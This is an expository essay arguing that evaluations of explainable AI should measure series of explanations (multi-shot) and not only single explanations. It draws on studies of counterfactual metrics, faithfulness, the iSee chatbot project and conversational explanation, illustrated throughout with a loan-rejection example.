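# Why evaluations of AI explanations need multi-shot measures

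## How explanations of AI systems are usually evaluated

Explainable AI is the field of research on making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Banks, hospitals and employers use models that are too complex for anyone to follow step by step, and researchers build methods for explaining them. An explanation is information given to a person about why an AI system produced an output or how it generally behaves. Researchers usually evaluate explanations by scoring them one at a time, although most people who work with an AI system see many.

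### Four explanations of one rejection

Suppose an applicant asks a bank for a €15,000 loan. The applicant earns €2,400 a month, started their current job eight months ago and missed a card payment last year. The bank's model estimates a 58% chance of repayment, below the 65% cut-off, so the bank refuses.

A *feature attribution* scores each item in the application by how much it changed the estimate: time in job −11 points, missed payment −6, income +4. Two well-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs on slightly altered versions of the application, and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as that the model would have approved a request for €11,000. An *example-based explanation* shows similar cases,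 such as three earlier applicants with short job histories whom the model also turned down. A chatbot would explain in sentences, perhaps saying that eight months in a job is too short and that lenders like to see a year.

These explanations give the applicant different information. The attribution shows what counted, but not how much would have to change. The counterfactual gives a target but leaves out everything else, including the missed payment. The examples leave the applicant to work out which resemblance matters. The chatbot's answer is the easiest to read and the only one that lets the applicant ask a follow-up question, but it may be a sound argument for the rejection that has little to do with the bank's calculation. Some researchers accept this. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI treats an explanation as a well-founded argument for a conclusion, which need not reflect what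 the model did. Stumpf, Teso and Daly record his view in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre.

The best kind of explanation also depends on the work it supports. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) describes interviews about two financial systems that both showed staff a feature attribution. Fraud detection staff found a list of factors insufficient, because fraud depends on how the factors combine into a plausible story. Credit approval staff didn't mention needing this.

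All four explanations of the loan are *local*, meaning that they concern one decision. A *global* explanation would describe the model as a whole, for instance by showing which items it weighs most across all applicants.

### Computed metrics, ratings and tasks

Researchers evaluate explanations by computing some property of them, by asking people for their opinion of them, or by giving people a task that the explanations should help with.

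Researchers most often compute *faithfulness*, also called correctness or fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of estimating it. Perturbation tests alter the features that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. If the bank's model still estimates about 58% after someone replaces eight months in the job with eight years, the attribution was wrong to rank that feature first. Localisation tests use artificial data in which the researcher has planted the deciding feature, and measure how much the explanation overlaps with it. Neither test measures the model's reasoning directly. Perturbation results depend on how the researcher alters the feature, and localisation tests assume that an accurate model uses the planted feature,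 which it may not. The two tests can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

A simpler method is to ask users to read an explanation and rate how clear, detailed, useful or satisfying it is. Ratings cost little to collect, and for some purposes evaluators only want to know the user's opinion. But people can feel satisfied with an explanation while their understanding is patchy or wrong, as Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) caution in *Measures for explainable AI*.

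The best-known task is the *simulation test*, in which people predict what the AI system will output on new cases. In the forward version, a person would see another applicant's file and predict whether the bank's model approves it. In the counterfactual version, the person sees a file, the model's decision and an explanation, and then predicts the decision on an edited copy of the file. The details of the test matter because many explanations reveal the answer. LIME's output, for example, includes the predicted probability. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) therefore used different cases for explanation and testing in the forward test, and compared each person's accuracy with their accuracy before seeing any explanations. They also balanced the cases so that nobody could succeed by guessing the true label, and required a prediction on every case.

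With these controls, most methods showed no clear benefit. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by about 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, and explanations that made comparisons with typical cases raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by a similar amount. The study had only 32 participants, so the other methods may well have had effects it was too small to detect. Users' ratings of explanations did not predict how much those explanations helped in the counterfactual test. An approach that combined four kinds of explanation got some of the best ratings but brought no clear gain in accuracy.

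### Mental models, trust and reliance

Simulation tests are meant to measure a person's *mental model*, their idea of how the AI system behaves. A loan applicant who concludes that the bank counts a short job history against people has a mental model, which may be right, wrong, or right only for small loans.

*Trust* is easily confused with *reliance*, which means acting on the AI's advice. Over-reliance is acting on that advice when it is wrong. Trust is an attitude towards the system or, in the wording of the Dagstuhl report, a relation between someone who trusts and someone or something trusted. A loan officer who follows the model because bank policy requires it relies on it without necessarily trusting it. Researchers mostly have to ask people about their trust, but they can observe reliance. For example, they can ask the officer for a decision, show the model's recommendation, ask again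 and count how often the officer's decision changes.

Hoffman and colleagues bring these ideas together in a list of six things to measure:

1. The *goodness* of an explanation, judged in advance and out of context by researchers who did not build the system.
2. The user's *satisfaction* with it, judged after working with the system.
3. The user's mental model. Prediction is one way to elicit it; others include thinking aloud, drawing a diagram and picking out errors in a faulty explanation.
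4. *Curiosity*, meaning what made the user want an explanation. A bad explanation can suppress it, by drowning people in detail or making them feel ignorant.
5. Whether trust and reliance are appropriate, which includes justified mistrust.
6. The performance of the person and the AI together on the actual job.

The framework assumes that good explanations satisfy users and improve their mental models, and that better mental models lead to appropriate trust and better performance. Hoffman and colleagues offer these links as hypotheses, and some of them look doubtful. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior. In another, people controlled a simulated factory well while misunderstanding how it worked. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method to elicit a mental model.

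### A typical study, from stimulus to score

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that closely follows the usual procedure. The experiment tested whether computed metrics predict what people think of an explanation, so it needed both metric scores and people's ratings for the same items.

The researchers trained a classifier on each of three public datasets: mushrooms (edible or poisonous), lifestyle data (seven levels of obesity) and heart disease (present or absent). For each test case, an algorithm searched for a counterfactual, a nearby case that the classifier would put in a different class. Many searches failed. The researchers sampled 85 counterfactuals from the successful searches, with a wide spread of metric values. Online participants first saw a worked example about credit risk, then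 went through twelve explanations, four per dataset. Each explanation was a table showing the original case beside the altered one, with the changes highlighted and a short text underneath.

For each explanation the participant answered five questions, on a four-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". Is the model's prediction accurate? Is the explanation understandable, plausible, detailed enough, satisfying? In the end 167 people supplied about 24 sets of answers per explanation. The answers to the five questions went together closely, so the researchers averaged them into a single quality score. (One of the five asks about the model and not the explanation, so the score partly reflects what people thought of the prediction.)

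This is a *single-shot* evaluation, meaning that each explanation answers one query and is scored on its own, regardless of whether a participant saw it first or twelfth.

The researchers then computed seven metrics for the same 85 items. Here *x* is the original case and *x′* the counterfactual.

| Metric | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features that differ between *x* and *x′* |
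| Proximity | Total size of the changes, Σ\|*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*\| |
| Closeness | Average distance from *x′* to its five nearest neighbours in the training data |
| Diversity | How independent the changed features are of one another: the average, over all pairs, of 1 minus their normalised mutual information |
| Oracle score | Probability of the target class according to the model, times the same probability according to a second, separately trained model |
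| Trust score | Distance from *x′* to the nearest other class, divided by its distance to the predicted class |
| Completeness | Share of the SHAP importance of the top five features that belongs to features the counterfactual changes |

For the applicant who would only have had to ask for €11,000, sparsity is 1, which is close to the best possible value. The trust score does not measure people's trust.

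Across all 85 explanations only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score (*r* = 0.31); the other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. Within datasets the pattern was stranger. For mushrooms, several metrics correlated negatively with ratings, at −0.38 to −0.64, which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity the correlations were mostly positive, some as high as 0.52, and for heart disease there was nothing significant. (The paper codes "definitely yes" as 1 and mentions no reversal, so the signs may run the other way. The disagreement between datasets stands in either case.)

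To test whether the metrics do better in combination, the researchers used each of the 127 possible subsets of the seven metrics to predict the ratings with five types of statistical model. They measured success by *R²* on held-out data, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average rating. Perfect prediction gives 1, guessing the average gives 0, and anything worse is negative. The mean *R²* was −0.47 for random forests, −0.89 for nearest neighbours, −1.25 for linear regression and −1.87 for XGBoost. The fifth type, generalised additive models, often failed to produce a stable fit. The researchers present one case in detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. The best random forest in that case reached an *R²* of 0.33 with three metrics, and adding more metrics lowered it.

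The negative averages are partly due to the small sample. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, a flexible model will overfit even where a modest relationship exists, and the study had good power only for large effects (a correlation of 0.5 or an *R²* of 0.4). Individual raters also agreed little with one another, which limits how well anything could predict their scores. But 0.33 is the best of many attempts, so it probably overstates how well the metrics predict those scores. The study is decent evidence that these metrics cannot replace users' opinions, but it does not show that the two are unrelated.

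People's ratings of an explanation don't show how well they understood it, so a metric could fail to predict ratings and still identify the explanations people learn from. Baer and colleagues tested this for faithfulness. They showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether one short stretch held a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch, but the researchers shifted it so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region, depending on the group. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer on 20 more without feedback. The groups got 69%, 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% right, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

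Faithfulness therefore affects how well people do, but unevenly. The difference between 100% and 85% faithfulness was statistically inconclusive, and going from 55% to 70% had no detectable benefit. Even in the 100% group, which did best, some people did very well while others stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could name the rule. People's ratings of the explanations tracked their own accuracy only in that group.

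### How researchers judge the practice

Much research on explainable AI never tests explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7%, tested explanations on people. The true share is almost certainly higher, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a term many researchers use. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers that contain user studies. But as Suh and colleagues point out, even if their count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%.

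The studies that do involve people are difficult to compare. Kim, Maathuis and Sent reviewed 73 papers, published up to late 2023, that tested explanations with users, and found 30 different properties under evaluation. Trust in the system was the most common, evaluated in 46 of the 77 studies in those papers, followed by understanding of the system in 31. (The search terms included "trust" and "understandable", which inflates both.) Only 19 of the 73 papers used an evaluation framework that at least one other paper in the sample also used. The rest created their own measures or adapted them from elsewhere. Even the four studies that used the satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues all modified it. If one study finds that explanations raise trust and another finds that they do not, it is often impossible to tell whether the results differ because of the users or because of the questions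 they were asked.

Of the 73 papers in the review, 51 used only local explanations. Just one study measured engagement with the system, and none evaluated how much control users had over the explanations. The review excluded image systems and chatbots, so its findings don't cover them.

Simone Stumpf's talk at Dagstuhl was titled "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?", and Timo Speith had counted nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. The researchers there mainly complained that current criteria look only at the explanation method and neglect the person using it. They wanted researchers to check faithfulness first, then test a person's understanding before and after the explanations, and compare what people think they understand with what they can show. They also found some criteria missing or badly defined, including efficiency, which for them included the number of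 explanations a person needs.

### Two separate gaps

That last criterion concerns a different problem from most of the others, though the two are easily confused. One problem is that a computed score may not predict what a person gets out of an explanation. The other is that a score for a single explanation, whether a person or a metric produced it, may not predict what several explanations of the same system do together. Explanations judged together are called *multi-shot*.

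Even a metric that predicted users' ratings perfectly would still score each explanation separately. Suppose a loan applicant reads a feature attribution that emphasizes their short job history and a counterfactual that mentions only the size of the loan. The two scores would not measure the effect of reading both, which might confuse the applicant or teach them more than either explanation could alone. Evaluations can also use several explanations without involving people. For example, *stability*, a common computed metric, measures whether similar cases receive similar explanations, which requires at least two explanations.

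Studies with people often show each participant a series of explanations without examining the series itself. The participants who rated counterfactuals saw four in a row about each dataset. In the line-chart experiment, the group with fully faithful heatmaps began to predict reliably above chance at around the seventh practice chart, so the final test measured something that had built up over several explanations. Hoffman and colleagues note that researchers have typically measured trust once, after the last task. They suggest repeating a few questions after single trials or blocks of trials, though this would tire the participants. The Dagstuhl group's model study concerns a nurse who must choose which patient gets an intensive-care bed. Each participant makes a series of these decisions with the AI's help, then fills in a questionnaire on trust and satisfaction at the end.

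## What counts as a multi-shot explanation

The narrowest definition of "multi-shot" comes from iSee, a European research project that built a chatbot for explaining AI systems. Under that definition, the explanations for the nurse in the Dagstuhl group's model study might not count as multi-shot, because a single technique could produce all of them.

### The iSee project

Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen, the Complutense University of Madrid, University College Cork and the telecoms company BT set up iSee ("Intelligent Sharing of Explanation Experience") to help developers who need to add explanations to an AI system but don't know which method to use. In *iSee*, Caro-Martínez, Recio-García and colleagues (2024) describe a platform with 67 methods, which they call explainers. A developer enters details of the AI system, its users and the questions those users ask. The platform finds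 earlier projects with similar details and recommends the combination of explainers those projects used.

The project calls such a combination an *explanation strategy*. Its original description also used the term for single methods, and called combinations "composite" strategies. The later paper *iSee* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) uses "strategy" to mean a combination of explainers for a particular user or group of users, and calls this approach "multi-shot". A bank might have one strategy for loan applicants and another for trainee loan officers.

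An *explanation experience* is what happens when a person uses a strategy. *Behaviour Trees for Creating Conversational Explanation Experiences* (Wijekoon, Corsar and Wiratunga, 2022) defines it as an interaction with a chatbot in which the user says what they want to know, receives explanations, may argue with them and can rate the result. The project also uses the phrase for the entries in its database, each containing a strategy, feedback, and a description of an AI system and its users.

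### How the chatbot picks the next explanation

iSee represents a strategy as a *behaviour tree*, a kind of flow chart that originated in computer games. The chatbot works through the branches from left to right, and each step ends in success or failure. At a *sequence* node the chatbot continues until a step fails. At a *priority* node it continues until a step succeeds. Explainers can sit under a priority node, where success means that the user is satisfied.

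The tree for loan applicants has two explainers. Applicants who ask why the bank refused them get a feature attribution, and those who ask what would change the decision get a counterfactual. If the applicant is satisfied, the chatbot stops. Otherwise it presents the other explanation and then stops regardless, to avoid repeating itself.

"Failure" here only means that the user wants something more. In a sample conversation by Wijekoon and colleagues, a clinician is checking an X-ray that an AI system has classified as showing a fracture, and asks for similar images. After seeing two, the clinician says they understand why the system found a fracture, and asks what else it can tell them. The chatbot records a failure and then shows a picture of the areas that led to the classification. Anyone counting failures in the log would conclude that the similar images hadn't worked, although the clinician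 had said the opposite.

The project's later *Intent Fulfilment Framework* distinguishes between reasons for wanting another explanation. *Tell me more* (Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues, 2024) sorts users' questions by five intents. A user may want to know how well the system performs (effectiveness), what to do about its output (actionability), whether it follows laws and ethical standards (compliance), how it reaches decisions (transparency) or where its defects lie (debugging). The framework recommends a type of explanation for each question and, for some questions, follow-ups. A *complement* adds to the original explanation, a *replacement* substitutes for it and a *validation* checks it. A rejected loan applicant might ask why, get a feature attribution and request a complement. The applicant might then ask what to change, get a counterfactual and request a validation before acting on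 it. The chatbot would then show similar applications as the validation.

Wijekoon and colleagues tried this with 54 people who played the part of loan applicants. For each question, 25 of them got only the recommended explanation, while the other 29 could also follow up. The group with follow-ups was more satisfied overall. But only that group could get text explaining the charts, which several people in the other group asked for, so the difference in satisfaction may be due more to the text than to being able to follow up.

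### From one answer to a conversation

The project's most explicit definitions are in the glossary of Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, a paper that presents a questionnaire about whole experiences. In slightly simplified form they are:

- *Single-shot explanation*: a process that provides a lone explanation to answer a specific query.
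- *Multi-shot explanation*: a process that uses multiple techniques to give two or more alternative or complementary insights into one AI system or output.
- *XAI experience*: a process in which someone interacts with an explainable AI system to gain knowledge or understand it better.

Only the definition of an experience mentions interaction, so a letter from the bank with both a feature attribution and a counterfactual would be a multi-shot explanation even if the applicant could not reply.

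The glossary illustrates the terms with a conversation about another rejected loan. The applicant asks why, and the chatbot replies that a recent credit inquiry suggests high risk. It adds that the application would have succeeded if the inquiry had been more than a month old. The applicant asks what else would help. The chatbot says that the applicant's "consolidated risk marker" is 77 and that raising it above 88 would help. The applicant asks how the bank calculates this marker, and learns that it combines their payment history, credit utilisation, length of credit history and types of account. Finally, the applicant asks for an example of someone in a similar situation who got credit, and the chatbot gives a couple.

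The applicant who wanted €15,000 could have much the same conversation. They might learn that the bank would have approved €11,000 and ask what else would help. If the answer is more time in their job, they might ask for examples of people who reapplied after a year.

According to Wijekoon and colleagues, each answer is a single-shot explanation and the whole conversation is a multi-shot one. The distinction affects how one would judge the answers. The answer about the risk marker is poor by itself because it relies on a term the applicant has never heard, but in the conversation the applicant only has to ask one more question. The opening answer has a problem that emerges only later. If waiting a month is enough to get the loan, it is unclear why the applicant should also raise the risk marker. Perhaps an older inquiry would raise it automatically, or perhaps the two pieces of advice conflict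 even though each looks fine alone.

This conversation fits the glossary's definition because it uses several techniques, including a counterfactual and examples. A conversation made up only of counterfactuals would not strictly fit. The project's practice is broader than its definition, because the Intent Fulfilment Framework allows a follow-up of the same type as the original explanation, such as another counterfactual that suggests different changes.

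### Four kinds of repetition

In the broader sense, where explanations are judged together, they can accumulate in four ways. The iSee definition requires only several techniques.

| Several... | Example | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques for one output | The applicant gets a feature attribution and a counterfactual for the same refusal | The set of explanations of that output |
| Turns in one conversation | The applicant asks the chatbot follow-up questions | The conversation |
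| Cases | A loan officer reviews 40 applications, each with a feature attribution | The series of cases |
| Sessions | The officer uses the system every week for three months | The person's history with the system |

When several techniques explain the same decision, a single-shot measure doesn't capture how their explanations relate. LIME might rank the missed payment as the main reason for a refusal, while SHAP ranks the short time in the job first. Both could do well on a test of faithfulness because they define importance differently, but the applicant would still not know which problem to fix. Two explanations can also be equally useful but so similar that one is redundant.

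In a conversation, the quality of an answer depends on what came before it. *Explanation as a process* (Finzel, Tafler and colleagues, 2021) presents a system in which users move through a tree of explanations, asking for text or images at the level of detail that suits their understanding so far. An answer from deep in the tree could confuse someone who had skipped the levels above it.

Caro-Martínez and colleagues on the iSee team had 20 engineers, managers and desk agents play clinicians or hospital managers and question a chatbot about X-rays. One explanation was a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to the AI's classification. When the heatmap came first in the conversation, 33% of the ratings of whether it was detailed enough were positive, compared with 100% when it came second and 25% when it came third. These percentages probably come from a handful of people. In conversations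 with four explanations, every rating of the heatmap's detail was negative, wherever it appeared. This may be because dissatisfied people kept asking questions, not because longer conversations made people dissatisfied.

A series of cases can teach a person something that no individual explanation contains. After seeing 40 applications with explanations, a loan officer might notice that a short job history only matters for large loans. But if all 40 applicants had been in their jobs for a decade, the officer would learn nothing about short job histories, however good each explanation was. A score for one explanation can't show whether the officer was still reading the explanations by the thirtieth application.

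Over several sessions, people forget and AI systems change. If the bank retrains its model in the second month, explanations from the first month can mislead the officer even though they were accurate at the time.

The four kinds often occur together. For example, an officer who questions a chatbot about every application, week after week, encounters at least three of them. A finding about "multi-shot explanations" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say what they repeated.

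### Some hard cases

Some existing tools, such as Explainer Dashboard, show the results of several explainers at once. A dashboard with six panels about the same refusal is multi-shot because it uses several techniques, even though there are no turns. If the user can't ask for anything else, it is also a static explanation. It is harder to tell whether the panels are six explanations or one explanation in six parts. A table of changes with a sentence underneath, like those that Liedeker and colleagues used, is surely one explanation. The glossary suggests that panels are separate explanations if each could answer a query alone. Even then, a researcher who asks people to rate the panels one by one is running six single-shot evaluations, and won't find out if most users look at two panels and ignore the rest.

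In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) imagine a student called Kimi who gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times in one session. Each time, an AI tutor tells her to subtract 3 from both sides and then divide by 2. This is correct, but Kimi is misreading which term to isolate. The iSee definition doesn't count this as multi-shot, because the tutor uses one technique and offers one insight. Counting by turns gives three explanations, and the problem is that the tutor repeated itself. A rater who saw the explanations separately would give all three the same score.

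The tutor explains algebra rather than its own behaviour, so strictly speaking it isn't explaining an AI system. But a bank's chatbot could make the same mistake by telling a confused applicant three times that eight months in a job is too short.

A what-if tool lets people change an input and see the new output. The €15,000 applicant could try €12,000, then a longer time in the job, then no missed payment. One result may reveal little. A refusal at €12,000 is informative mainly because the applicant already knows that the bank would approve €11,000, so the limit must lie in between. These queries count as turns rather than cases because the applicant is still asking about one real decision.

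*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) proposes giving people a limited number of such queries, which it calls a "multi-shot approach to counterfactuals". The approach involves only one technique, so this use of the term has little in common with iSee's. Its aim is to help people contest decisions, and the paper argues that ordinary counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in the data. Suppose the bank had recorded an applicant's eight years in the job as eight months. Telling the applicant that it would have approved €11,000 would not reveal the mistake. If the applicant entered their true details and saw an approval, they would have grounds to complain.

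Suppose an assistant told a loan officer last week that an application was refused because of a short job history, and today it says only that a new refusal has the same cause. This explanation is almost useless when judged by itself, but it may be complete for the officer. The series is multi-shot because the officer remembers the earlier explanation, whether or not the assistant does. An assistant that starts afresh each session therefore also produces a series, though probably a more repetitive one.

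### The whole exchange as the unit

Mathur and Desai question whether a conversation contains separate explanations. They propose that the unit of explanation is the whole sequence of turns that produced and refined it, including interruptions, requests to rephrase, and remarks that explain nothing. In iSee's loan conversation, each answer is an explanation, and the conversation is a collection of them. On Mathur and Desai's view, the answer about the risk marker and the question about how the bank calculates it belong to the same explanation.

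Their position paper bases its argument on three scenarios adapted from earlier research. In one, a medication app advises Margaret, who is 72, to discuss something with her doctor. She asks what she said that prompted this. The app replies that she reported fatigue on five of the last seven days, that her blood pressure averaged 142/91 and that her medication adherence score is 61%. She reads this twice, puts down her phone and doesn't raise the matter at her next appointment. Mathur and Desai accept that the language may be too technical, but they mainly criticize the app for delivering everything in one turn and not adapting to her confusion, although it had weeks of earlier exchanges to draw on. They may be right, but one plainly worded message might have worked just as well, and we can't tell from an invented scenario whether it would have.

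Another scenario shows why researchers would still have to check individual statements. David is planning a weekend trip and asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors, so it prioritised family-friendly parks. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether his preferences influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant put together a plausible reason afterwards. An evaluation of the whole exchange might therefore score it highly even if the explanation were false. Mathur and Desai recognise this danger of unwarranted trust, and regard traditional measures as necessary but insufficient.

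It is also hard to say where a sequence begins. David stated his preferences before he asked for an explanation, and the explanation makes no sense without them, so they presumably belong to the sequence. By the same reasoning, Margaret's sequence might include weeks of conversation. Mathur and Desai give no rule for deciding where to start, so two researchers could divide the same log differently. Larger units also leave fewer items to compare. If 50 people each have a conversation with four answers, a researcher has 200 answers to score but only 50 sequences, probably no two of them alike.

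The proposal is about conversation, so it doesn't cover everything people might call multi-shot. When a loan officer silently reads 40 feature attributions, for example, there is no exchange to analyse, so the series of cases remains the natural unit.

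## The argument that scores for single explanations are not enough

Treating a conversation or a run of 40 applications as one unit makes more work for researchers. It is only worth doing if the value of the whole can differ from what the scores of its parts suggest. The argument that it can, and that evaluations should therefore measure it, goes like this:

1. The purpose of explanations is understanding, and understanding builds up.
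2. What an explanation adds depends on what the user already knows, what they have already heard and what they can ask next.
3. So scores for single explanations do not determine the value of a series, and the best single explanations need not form the best series.
4. Many users meet explanations in series.

Therefore researchers should take at least some of their measurements on the series.

Three works provide most of the support for these claims. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews findings from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. *Explanation as a Social Practice* (Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues, 2020) applies research on conversation and child development to AI systems. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes Glass-Box, a voice-operated program that explains loan decisions and answers follow-up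 questions. All three focus more on how AI systems should explain themselves than on how to score those explanations, so whether they support conclusions about evaluation needs checking.

### Understanding builds up

Miller follows the psychologist Denis Hilton in treating explanation as a conversation in which one person transfers knowledge to close a gap in the other's. Checking whether the gap has closed takes more than asking the other person to repeat what they heard. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that they should also be able to answer new questions, as a simulation test requires. An applicant who can repeat that eight months in a job is too short, but has no idea whether a year would be enough, has learned little about the bank's model.

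Rohlfing and colleagues object that researchers usually treat the gap as fixed before the explaining starts. In everyday conversation people discover what they don't know as they go along, so the thing to be explained is a "moving target". In simplified notation, their model has three quantities, all of which can change from one moment *t* to the next:

- *U(t)*, what the listener currently understands
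- *M(t)*, the explainer's estimate of *U(t)*, based on the listener's questions, reactions and mistakes
- *G(t)*, what the explainer wants the listener to understand

The explainer compares *M(t)* with *G(t)* and chooses the next explanation to reduce the difference. Suppose a bank adviser wants a refused applicant to understand that their short time in the job counted most. The applicant replies, "So I should find a better-paid job?" The applicant has misunderstood, because a new job would set them back to zero months, so the adviser lowers *M(t)* and explains that the model looks at time with the current employer. If the applicant then says they only want to know when to reapply, *G(t)* changes too. Rohlfing and colleagues call the checking *monitoring* and the adjusting *scaffolding*, a term from research on how adults help children with tasks slightly beyond their abilities. Because both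 *M(t)* and *G(t)* can change during the conversation, a score for a single explanation only measures how well it addresses the gap at one moment.

Rohlfing and colleagues cite an experiment in which pairs of people who couldn't monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. But such results come from research on human interaction in general, and they say researchers still need to verify the findings for explanatory conversations.

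Explanations can also add up logically, not just psychologically, because each one can reveal a different part of the model. Glass-Box explains a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of simple tests. Each counterfactual exposes at least one threshold in the tree. If an applicant would have got the loan had they been older than 25, then the tree must test whether applicants are over 25. Sokol and Flach warn that someone who collected enough of these explanations could reconstruct the tree and game it. Every explanation might get a perfect score on a metric such as sparsity, but those scores wouldn't measure how much the explanations reveal together.

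This argument applies only to explanations that should enable people to predict, question or correct a system, which few people could do for a complex model after a single case. Some explanations aren't meant to produce that understanding. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, acknowledge that some users don't care how a system works and just want to get on with their job. Rohlfing and colleagues accept that partial knowledge can be enough to act on. For example, an applicant who only wants to know whether the bank has recorded their salary correctly needs one sentence.

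### What the user already knows

Miller describes a formal account of explanation in which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define precisely how an explanation depends on prior knowledge. They represent a person's knowledge as the set of situations the person considers possible. An explanation removes enough of these situations to make the cause clear.

Suppose a bank tells three refused applicants that it would have turned them down even if they hadn't missed a payment. Anna had already narrowed the reason down to the missed payment or her short time in the job, so she now knows it was her short time in the job. Ben was also considering the size of the loan and a mistake in the records, so he still has three possibilities. Carla had already ruled out the missed payment and learns nothing. The explanation is equally faithful, short and clear in all three cases.

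People adjust their explanations to what the listener already knows. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, which Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants chose causes that they thought the listener didn't know. This supports the argument only indirectly, because the experiment shows how people select explanations, not how much listeners gain from them.

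Explaining what someone already knows may even be harmful. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) points out that it could wrongly suggest to people that they haven't understood. But whoever writes a static explanation has to guess about its readers, and *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) argues that experts' guesses are almost always inaccurate.

Users' knowledge of a system also changes as they use it. Miller expects people to need fewer explanations over time, because they can predict more of what the system does and its outputs surprise them less. An explanation that appears unprompted beside every decision could therefore become a distraction. A loan officer might reasonably rate a feature attribution as helpful at first and a very similar one as clutter by the end of the week.

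Glass-Box illustrates why the choice of follow-up questions matters. A user who asks why the bank refused a loan gets the shortest available counterfactual. They can then request one that includes or leaves out a particular feature, such as age, or ask what-if questions. If they keep asking "why?", they get longer and longer counterfactuals until there are none left.

Sokol and Flach demonstrated the program to 6 experts at a conference and 11 visitors to a research festival. Many were satisfied with the answers and said that the personalised explanations contained the information they wanted, unlike the default explanation at the start. The feedback was informal and came from people who had shown an interest in the device, so most users might react differently. Still, a rating taken after the first answer would probably have understated the program's value.

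Sokol and Flach also noticed that people tended to apply an answer about one fictional applicant to other, similar applicants, which the explanations didn't justify. People can discover this mistake by asking about a slightly different applicant, which they can't do when the answer comes in a letter.

Some designers have built this dependence into their systems. In the early 1990s Alison Cawsey developed EDGE, which kept a record of what each user knew and updated it when they answered a question or asked for clarification. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which the best strategy varies with the system's changing beliefs about the user. Systems like these have no fixed ranking of explanations from best to worst. However, the idea isn't proven just because designers find it plausible, and Miller describes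 the evaluation of EDGE as anecdotal.

### Picking the worse pair

Suppose a bank has three explanations of its model and wants to give two of them to its trainee loan officers. Researchers try each explanation on a separate group of trainees, using a simulation test with 100 applications, where guessing gets 50% right.

- Explanation A is a feature attribution that shows how the model treats time in the job. With this rule trainees can settle 40 applications. They guess the other 60 and get half of them right, so they score 40 + 30 = 70%.
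- Explanation B is a counterfactual that conveys the same rule less precisely. Trainees settle 36 of the same 40 applications and score 36 + 32 = 68%.
- Explanation C is a set of examples that shows how the model treats the size of the loan. Trainees settle 20 different applications and score 20 + 40 = 60%.

Based on these scores, the bank would pick A and B. But B only repeats what trainees learn from A, so they still get 70%. With A and C, they can settle 40 + 20 applications, plus ten that are borderline on both counts, by weighing time in the job against the size of the loan. They then settle 70 and guess 30, which gives 85%, so the best pair includes C, the explanation with the lowest score.

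These numbers are invented, but we can use them to work out when single scores would be a safe guide. The three scores are compatible with very different results for the pairs:

| How the explanations overlap | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, so the gains add up | 88% | 80% |
| By chance, so B settles 36% and C 20% of the applications that A leaves open | 81% | 76% |
| A and B teach the same rule and C a different one | 70% | 85% |

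If the explanations overlap only by chance or not at all, the two top scorers form the best pair. Single scores mislead when the high-scoring explanations resemble each other more than they resemble the low-scoring one. This may well be common. If one factor dominates a model, explanations that mention it will tend to do best on a simulation test, and a bank of top scorers will contain several versions of the same point.

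Researchers could partly avoid the problem by recording which applications each group could settle, not just how many. They would then see that A and B help with the same applications. If they assumed that trainees can use two rules as easily as one, they would predict 70% for A with B and 80% for A with C. They would choose the right pair, although they would miss the ten borderline applications. But they would be using information that the scores don't contain, about how the explanations relate to each other.

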